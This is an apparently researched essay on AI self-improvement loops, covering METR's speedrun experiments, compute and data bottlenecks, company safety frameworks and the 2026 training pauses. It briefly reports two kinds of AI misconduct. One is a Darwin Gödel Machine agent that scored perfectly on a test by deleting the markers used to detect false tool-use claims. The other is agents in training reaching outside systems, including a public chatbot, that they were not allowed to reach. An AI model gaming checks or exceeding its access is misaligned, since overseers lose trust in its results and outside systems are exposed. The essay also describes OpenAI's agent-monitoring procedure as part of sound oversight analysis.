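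Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the whole branch of agents descended from it, because an agent that is good at coding tests may not be good at producing better agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

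The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced an agent that cheated in a separate test. The test rewarded agents for no longer falsely claiming to have used tools, and this agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect such claims.

### One percent back to Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improved the training of the language model it runs on. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that a person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores solutions. Gemini models propose changes, the scoring program tests them, and the best versions go into the next prompts. AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models, so a better Gemini should find better changes.

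AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel that multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. It found a way of dividing up the work that made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Optimizing the kernel took days. Novikov and colleagues say it would have taken engineers several months, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing power.

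The two speed-up figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. In the earlier calibration of loop strength, one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index took 15 percent more efficiency, so a 1 percent efficiency gain adds about 0.07 of a point. An improvement this small in Gemini would hardly help AlphaEvolve find further improvements.

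A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly use the system to design chips, but gave no new figure for Gemini's training time. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The contrast with Google's 1 percent suggests that gains depend heavily on how much room for improvement earlier engineers left, although both figures come from Google, which sells AlphaEvolve.

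### What $10,000 of agents can find

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In April, METR (2026) classified all 77 records. Four were credited to an AI agent alongside a person. None of those four contained a deep idea, though one agent found a bug that people had overlooked for months. Recent human records were similarly shallow, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

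In July, METR (2026) used the contest to compare agents and people on equal budgets. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. At budgets below the horizon, the agent would achieve more than the person, and at larger budgets it would achieve less.

METR calculated from interviews with two leading contestants and an AI system's estimates that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 percent improvement. This cost had barely changed while the training time halved from 3 minutes to 1.5, so β in Jones's equation was close to zero over that range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The earliest records had cost only about $200 per percent, mostly because contestants were copying known techniques.

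METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each and 32 chips, and let them work for up to five days. It re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, because training times vary by chance.

| Model | Confirmed speed-up | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |

METR estimates that people would have achieved about 4 percent for $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He called most of them "fiddling with knobs". He rejected some, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target, because they relied on the exact finishing line.

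The dollar figures depend heavily on how much a 1 percent improvement is assumed to cost people. If it costs $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The order of the models hardly changes. METR's set-up also wasted money on experiments, which took 70 to 90 percent of most budgets, but METR thinks a cheaper set-up would probably not raise the highest speed-up.

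### Picking the low apples

If an agent beats a person on a budget of $2,000, why not run it five times and get five times the gain? Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. Let λ be the share of apples within its reach. With spending of x_H on people and x_A on agents, who find apples at rates r_H and r_A, the share left on the tree is

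λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H).

The table assumes that the robot can reach 20 percent of the apples and finds those ten times as fast as a person does.

| Spending | Robot alone picks | Person alone picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 17.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 19.9% | 39.3% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 63.2% |

The person overtakes the robot when spending is just under 2, which is the expenditure horizon. A second robot would find most of the low apples already gone. The cheapest plan is to spend about 0.8 on the robot and the rest on people, who then continue at the same proportional rate as before.

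In this model, each new generation of AI brings a burst of progress that soon fades. Cunningham and Shetty estimate only loosely how much a generation finds, putting it at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. The curves in METR's experiment had roughly the predicted shape, with quick early gains followed by little more. Cunningham and Shetty also work at METR, so the experiment isn't an independent test. The model leaves out the help AI gives people and any shortage of computing power for experiments.

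The robot can improve itself if the apples make it taller. Suppose each apple adds 2 centimetres to its reach, and each extra centimetre of reach gives it 0.4 more apples. The loop gain is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so ten extra apples lead to eight more, then 6.4, and so on, for a total of 50 including the first ten. With 0.6 apples per centimetre, the gain is 1.2 and the robot keeps growing. The gain depends on how densely the apples hang just above the robot's present reach, so it can rise or fall as the robot grows. The robot's past growth, whether fast or slowing, therefore doesn't show whether there is a dense branch higher up.

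### From a speedrun to a laboratory

A speedrun gives the agent an exact score to improve, but much AI research has no such score, and finding one can be most of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. So an agent's success on a fixed goal probably overstates how much of a laboratory's work it could do alone.

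Small experiments also favour ideas that are cheap to test. A speedrun takes less than two minutes, but checking a change to a leading company's model can require millions of dollars of computing. Some ideas carry over. Muon, a training method a person invented for the speedrun, later helped train much larger models such as Kimi K2. But METR cites research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues which found that the largest efficiency gains came from methods whose benefits grow with scale, and a test on a tiny model can miss those.

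The contest also fixes the chips and the training text. This helps isolate the effect of better algorithms, but it excludes the loops in which AI revenue pays for more computers or data. A faster NanoGPT also doesn't make Opus 4.8 better at research, so METR measured the returns to an agent's effort, not a complete loop. To close the loop, researchers would have to use an agent's discoveries to train the next model that runs the agent. Zhang and colleagues left this for later because training such models takes too much computing power.

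Finally, METR tested agents working alone, whereas laboratories mostly use them to assist people. A person might spot which of an agent's 650 variants contains a general idea, and the two could achieve more together than either could alone. But AI assistance could also slow people down, as it did experienced programmers in METR's 2025 trial.

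## Which limits could end an AI acceleration, and at what level?

An acceleration in AI research would end when its loop strength fell below one or when little was left to improve. Shortages of computing power, human labour, data, electricity or money could each contribute. Some would weaken the loop, while others would lengthen the delay around it or cap its total gains. Estimates of where these limits would stop the acceleration differ enormously. Under one plausible formula, an unlimited number of AI researchers would only double the pace of research, but some researchers think software could become more than a million times as efficient.

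### Ideas and experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If better ideas can make up for fewer tests, labour and experiments are substitutes. If every idea needs its own test, they are complements, and extra researchers soon have nothing to test their ideas on. Let N be research labour and K the computing power for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start. A simple formula for complements is

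research output = 1/(0.5/N + 0.5/K).

With K fixed at 1, ten times the labour gives 1.8 times the output, and unlimited labour gives only twice the output. At first, 1 percent more labour adds 0.5 percent to output, but once labour has grown tenfold, it adds only 0.09 percent. A feedback loop that works by adding researchers weakens in the same proportion, to less than a fifth of its initial strength.

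Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs uses σ percent more computing power per researcher. The inputs are complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one. In the formula above, σ is 0.5. The table compares this value with two others, again with equal weights and K fixed at 1.

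| Research labour | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.83 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 266 |
| unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit |

The middle column corresponds to a case that Tom Davidson considers in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where unlimited AI researchers speed up software progress about 30-fold. Labour and experiments are complements there too, so experiments still limit research, but only once it is far faster than today. Lowering the weight on experiments from 0.5 to 0.2 in the first formula would also raise the ceiling, from 2 to 5.

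Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and computing power for 2014 to 2024, giving 27 yearly observations. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, a shortage of computing power wouldn't stop the loop.

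Their second estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. It differs from the first estimate because it counts as input the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. Those models grew so fast that such an experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's time, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as buyers do when they can't replace what they are buying. Whether labour can substitute for computing power therefore depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models.

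The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that number did change. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they calculated chip prices differently.

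People who expect a software explosion reply that researchers can use less compute on experiments by designing tests more carefully or extrapolating from small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off improvement like this doesn't change whether the loop explodes. To change that, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller tests.

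Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, so the same chips can test more such models. This helps a company lower the cost of existing abilities, but it helps less if every useful experiment has to match the scale of the company's newest and largest model.

A company could measure σ by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or computing power. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to improve on the existing evidence, which they consider weaker than most people realise.

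### The tasks that stay human

If AI made 90 percent of the work in a research project instantaneous, the remaining tenth would still take as long as before, so the whole project would run at most ten times as fast. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones similarly argues that scarce tasks limit the whole economy's output even when most tasks are abundant. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, an unlimited supply of something that accounts for 2 percent of costs raises output by only about 2 percent.

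The usual reply is that the human share needn't stay at a tenth. Tadepalli derives the most that a fixed staff could achieve, relative to working without AI, if AI had unlimited computing power for every task it can do:

ceiling = (1/s)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where s is the share of tasks that only people can do and σ now measures substitution between tasks. If tasks can't replace one another at all, σ is zero and a human share of one tenth gives a ceiling of 10, because the whole staff moves to the remaining tasks. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 370. Halving the human share to 5 percent raises it to about 2,200.

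Weak links therefore stop the acceleration only if AI takes over the remaining tasks too slowly. Tadepalli estimated how fast AI takes them over by combining METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete with data on how long tasks take people. His measure must exceed one for the acceleration to continue. It came to 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

A second condition, how quickly AI gets more research done with the same computing power, was much closer to failing. Its estimate was 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, and the second was the tighter one in 80 percent. On these figures, slow progress in efficiency is more likely to end an acceleration than the remaining human tasks are.

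However, the length of a task may be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. A person can sometimes judge in a minute that a research question isn't worth pursuing. If AI remained bad at such judgments, or if a law required people to approve each new system, the human share of the work would stop shrinking and would continue to limit how far the acceleration could go. Required approvals would also set a minimum loop delay, which would limit the growth rate.

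Tadepalli's model also leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and training. If there were a 50 percent chance, independent of everything else, that one of these limits would stop the loop, his estimate would fall from 49 percent to about 25 percent.

### Algorithms that need scale

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind this gain. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, these improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

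Much of the rest seems to come from changes that save more computation as models grow. The largest was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the type behind today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending both networks' performance curves to the size of training runs in 2023 gives a factor of 352.

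A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. All the factors together multiply to roughly 3,400, and on a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the two changes that depend on scale. But the estimate for 2023 relies on a very long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

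The measured rate of progress depends on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of ever larger modern Transformers with two older designs. Efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when the comparison is with an LSTM, but it doesn't grow at all when the comparison is with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, because the advantage is always a factor of two. A forecaster who uses the first figure would expect algorithms to keep improving even if computers stayed the same size, but in this example the whole trend comes from building larger computers.

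This is a serious problem for the software loop, which by definition must work without more computers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that the loop will keep accelerating, but acknowledges that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training runs stopped growing. That would halve the returns to research, lowering Chan and colleagues' central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.6 to 0.95, all below the threshold.

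Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way round the problem. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their companies kept buying larger ones. They had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed number of chips. AI systems that had to improve themselves on fixed computing power might look for such algorithms, as university groups already do to some extent. It is hard to estimate how much the AI systems would find, since nearly all the evidence comes from a period when computing power was growing rapidly.

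### Better programs or better data?

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better text reduced the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that most software progress comes from better data.

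These results may not hold for leading models. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, so they benefit more from careful selection. Patel and Han add that new designs made much larger training runs possible without failures, a benefit their experiment couldn't measure.

If data drove the progress, the loop could exhaust the supply of useful text. Most of the text collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can only improve the data so much. AI could speed up the filtering by trying different selections, training a small model on each and comparing the scores. But it would then reach that limit sooner, unless it could also write useful new text.

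Forethought argues that data shortages would slow the loop without ending its acceleration. Companies now pay human experts for examples to improve their data. Once AI surpasses the experts, it has to create better examples itself. New methods also lack the millions of explanations and programs that people have written for the old ones.

If these handicaps made every step take 50 percent longer, the first doubling of software quality in Chan and colleagues' model would take 6.75 months instead of 4.5. Each doubling would still take 76 percent as long as the one before, so progress would keep accelerating. Forethought thinks data shortages are unlikely to more than double the total time.

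This reasoning assumes that the handicap stays the same. If good examples became a third harder to create with every doubling, each doubling would take about as long as the last (0.76 × 1.33 ≈ 1), and the acceleration would end. The experiments in which models wrote and marked their own exercises are some evidence that this could happen, since most of the gain came in the first round. But in chess and Go, where a program can check who has won, AI systems reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves, without better human games.

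### Chips, electricity and money

Computing power for AI is still growing fast, but more slowly than before. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, down from Epoch AI's figure of roughly sixfold in 2023.

The leading AI companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply only if they take a larger share of it. If a company's computing power grew fivefold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, the company's share would double every year, going from an eighth to the whole in three years. In *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects that the top companies could capture a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total production.

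The effect on AI progress depends on the loop strength. A drop from fivefold to 2.5-fold growth cuts the continuous growth rate by 43 percent. If the loop strength is below one, slowing all outside inputs by that much would eventually slow algorithmic progress by 43 percent too. If the loop strength is above one from software alone, the acceleration would continue unless the slower growth in computing power weakened the loop.

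More money doesn't immediately buy more chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names two bottlenecks in 2025: high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. SK Hynix, a leading maker of this memory, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its output for 2026. New factories take years to build. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024.

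Data centres take less time to build. Epoch AI reports that the Colossus 1 site in Tennessee doubled its computing power in less than six months, and that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It also reports that one of the largest sites in 2026 had a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and had cost $35 billion.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site doubles every ten months. If that continued, a single site would need over 10 gigawatts in less than three years. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that all the world's AI chips needed about that much at the start of 2026, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 US data centre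 projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

Spending can't keep doubling for long either. Investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. If it doubled every year, it would exceed the world's present annual output of about $120 trillion within seven years. Only an economy that AI had greatly enlarged could support that spending, so this limit depends on the slower loop in which AI revenue pays for more computers.

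### The last physical limits

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit calculation, enough to erase 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. A calculation has to erase many bits, but even if it erased 1,000, the chip would use 240,000 times the minimum. Newer chips are more efficient but still use far more energy than the minimum.

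Ordinary transistors will run into other limits first, such as electrical resistance in the wires. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that they could become about 200 times as efficient as the chips of that time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months while their power needs doubled every year, so performance per watt rose by about 26 percent a year. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 23 years. (Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle get below Landauer's bound, but nobody has built a practical one.)

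Landauer's bound limits the number of calculations per joule, but software can also achieve more with each calculation. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could still become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times more efficient after AI has automated AI research, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. The wide range reflects how little is known about this ceiling. One reason to think it is high is that people learn a language from far less text than AI models need, which means that much better ways of learning must exist.

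### Is the ceiling low enough to matter?

Every runaway process eventually saturates, so the dispute is about whether the limits take effect before AI reaches a level worth worrying about.

Sceptics can point out that any single limit is enough to stop the loop. The two most serious limits, the need for experiments and the dependence of algorithms on scale, would apply from the start of a software explosion. If σ is 0.5, no number of AI researchers could more than double the pace. If the returns to research are half as large on fixed computers, the loop strength may never exceed one. Sceptics can make this case without invoking Landauer's bound or proving that intelligence has a maximum.

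But nobody has shown that any of these limits lies near the human level. A σ of 0.83 instead of 0.5 raises the ceiling on the pace of research from twofold to about 30-fold, enough to make a year's progress at today's pace in about 12 days. Even if research could never go more than ten times as fast as today, that would limit only its pace, and AI could still pass the human level, sooner than it would at today's pace. In their summary of the paper, however, Davidson and Houlden give a chance of about 60 percent that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, but only about 20 percent for more than ten years of progress.

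The distant limits will hardly affect the next few years, and the evidence on the near ones is too weak to rely on. The sceptics' case is stronger against a software explosion than against fast progress in general, because both of the main limits they cite ease as companies add chips. A company could test their case by keeping one research group's computing power fixed for a year while giving it increasingly capable AI. If the group's algorithms improved as fast as those of groups with growing resources, neither the need for experiments nor the need for scale would be limiting the feedback loop yet.

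How reassuring a limit is also depends on the danger. Someone who fears only a machine far beyond all human ability could take comfort from a limit of twice the current pace, since ten years of progress at today's pace would still take five. None of these limits comes early enough to help if the danger needs only slightly better systems than today's.

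## Could an AI research loop be interrupted in time?

Natural limits may take effect too late to prevent harm, so an AI acceleration might have to be interrupted deliberately. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training for weeks in 2026, which shows that a company can interrupt its own work. But they acted on their own judgment, mostly because of security concerns, and their rivals were free to continue. No company has yet stopped because its AI research had begun to accelerate.

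### What would trip it

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a threshold for automated AI research that the company can cross in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI capabilities could start to improve twice as fast as before, plausibly in large part because of automation, with further acceleration likely. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed brings two years' progress, an 81-fold gain.

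In July Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress doesn't count toward its threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. That moves the threshold closer to a loop strength of one, but at a loop strength of 0.9, progress could still speed up enough to cross it without being self-sustaining. It is also hard to tell whether progress has crossed the threshold. METR's October estimate of progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of two.

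OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two signs that AI has reached the Critical level, fully automated research. One is a superhuman research agent. The other is progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months, which would mean a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its successor o3 about every four weeks. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have taken three such steps before the second sign appeared.

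The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the first if it substantially speeds up AI progress, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost.

### What the companies have promised

At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't define that standard, so OpenAI would have to write the conditions for resuming development after it had already stopped.

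The same rule covers the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI has already had to apply it there. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. In the meantime, OpenAI paused many training and testing runs with Astra but allowed those that met its new security requirements. A Critical rating for self-improvement might likewise lead to a partial stop.

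Anthropic used to promise more. Until February 2026 it had pledged not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The rewritten policy commits it to a delay in only two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the research threshold:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
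- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safety measures are at least as good.

Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals, which is the most dangerous case. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause at any time, but this does not commit it to pausing.

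*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, points out that the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

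Google DeepMind's framework calls for tighter security at each level and for a safety review before large-scale use of such a model, including use inside the company.

The people who would interrupt an AI research loop work for the companies that would lose by stopping it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to go ahead. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers already create. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, which the leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outside reviewers can publish criticism of Anthropic's risk reports,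 but they can't stop a training run.

### Is the response fast enough?

OpenAI has a procedure for quickly pausing AI agents that misbehave. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. It can catch an agent breaking into a network, but research could accelerate without any agent breaking a rule.

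Checks on the pace of research are much slower. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, so software would improve by a factor of about 2.7 during a six-month delay at the start. After five doublings, which take 14 months, a six-month delay would be too long, because software quality in the model becomes infinite in less than five more months. Anthropic must publish an analysis sooner, within 30 days, if it finds that the risks of a new internal model significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. After five doublings, software would improve by a factor of 1.8 in 30 days.

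Another approach is to slow the loop down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days. A wait adds to the loop delay, which limits how fast a lead can grow. The table shows the shortest possible doubling time of a lead in Burtsev's model when the reproduction number is 1.5.

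| Loop delay without the rule | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10.3 months | 11.0 months | 15.3 months |
| 1 month | 1.7 months | 2.5 months | 6.8 months |

The rule has the largest effect on the fastest loops, where people have the least time to react. Like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, it gives people more time to act but doesn't prevent a runaway. The rule would also need to define "significantly more capable" so that a company couldn't avoid it by making many small upgrades.

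### The pauses of 2026

Between spring and September 2026, AI agents in tests or training at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside computer systems they were not supposed to reach. After the most serious incident, in July, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from working in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then restored the work case by case.

In August OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the July incident and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability, and used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested the safeguards and the model's behaviour in smaller runs, then restarted the large run on 28 August.

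A second pause followed in September, after an agent in training had reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said it would stop other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. This pause came closest to interrupting the research loop, because a model that can't use tools can do little research.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by late November OpenAI was referring to the suspension in the past tense and saying that it had hurt the company competitively. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that each model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to release. The company has also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

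Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 30 November it announced that it was also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend). No specific incident prompted this second delay. The company will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

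Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem alarmed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, though they had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons.

Such a delay interrupts only part of the loop. Anthropic's existing models can still help researchers find better methods, which can go into the January run. Some of the progress is therefore only postponed, and the next model may be a larger improvement than it would have been in November.

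### If only one laboratory stops

When laboratories learn from one another, stopping one can slow the others. Suppose each of three laboratories has an internal gain of 0.6 and also receives 0.25 of any improvement made at either of the others. Their joint gain is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, above the threshold of 1. If one stops and shares nothing, the joint gain of the other two is 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, so their successive improvements get smaller.

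Higher internal gains undo this result, as the table shows for the same amount of sharing.

| Internal gain of each | Three active | Two active | One active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| 1.05 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.05 |

In the second row, two laboratories have to stop before the gain falls below one. In the third, any laboratory left running can sustain the acceleration alone, so a pause has to include all of them. Nobody has measured these gains for real companies, so a company can't conclude from the first row that its own pause would be enough, or from the third that it would be useless.

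The example also assumes that the remaining laboratories don't change. If the paused company's researchers or customers moved to its rivals, the rivals' internal gains could rise. Laboratories in a joint pause could exchange safety methods, but exchanging ways to make AI more capable would raise the joint gain.

Burtsev simulates a similar problem between rival blocs of countries. Each bloc alone is below the threshold, but improvements that pass between them raise the joint reproduction number to about 1.15. Competition also makes each bloc put 20 percent more effort into research. In the simulation, AGI arrives after nine years, sooner than in his scenarios with competing laboratories. He chose these numbers as illustrations.

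### Should everyone slow down together?

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is now advancing too fast for people to steer it safely. In a September essay, he had proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls in place. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. In November, he also outlined legislation that would let authorities block models that reach set capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

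Developers would face less pressure to race if they slowed down together. In Conitzer's prisoner's dilemma, each developer does 0.25 better by starting than by not starting, so any guaranteed penalty above 0.25 would make it better off not starting, whatever its rival did. OpenAI similarly argues that shared standards would protect more careful companies from a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had already asked whether the whole field should slow down as systems capable of recursive self-improvement come closer.

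Opponents answer that rivals would continue. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its own pledge, arguing that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. This is a strong objection to stopping alone, but not to an agreement that binds every leading developer. Such an agreement has to include China, and each side needs a way to check that the other is complying. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

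Unused computing power could also build up during a pause. If the world's supply of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for sales, developers would have 2.5 times as many chips after a one-year pause, and AI could then improve in one large jump. After a six-week pause, they would have only about 11 percent more. An agreement could reduce the jump by limiting how quickly training grows after the restart, or by slowing development instead of stopping it. Fewer chips would also build up if companies expected the limits to last and bought less.

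Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits, for example in medicine. Supporters of slowing can reply that the delay is temporary, whereas people might never recover from losing control of AI. This argument holds only if the extra time makes AI safer, which is doubtful if researchers need more advanced models to discover what goes wrong with them. A short delay for a definite safety task, such as securing a research network, is therefore easier to justify than a long delay without one. Critics also worry that regulation would protect established companies from competition. Exempting small developers, as Anthropic suggests for some requirements, would reduce this problem but would not reduce large companies' influence over the rules.

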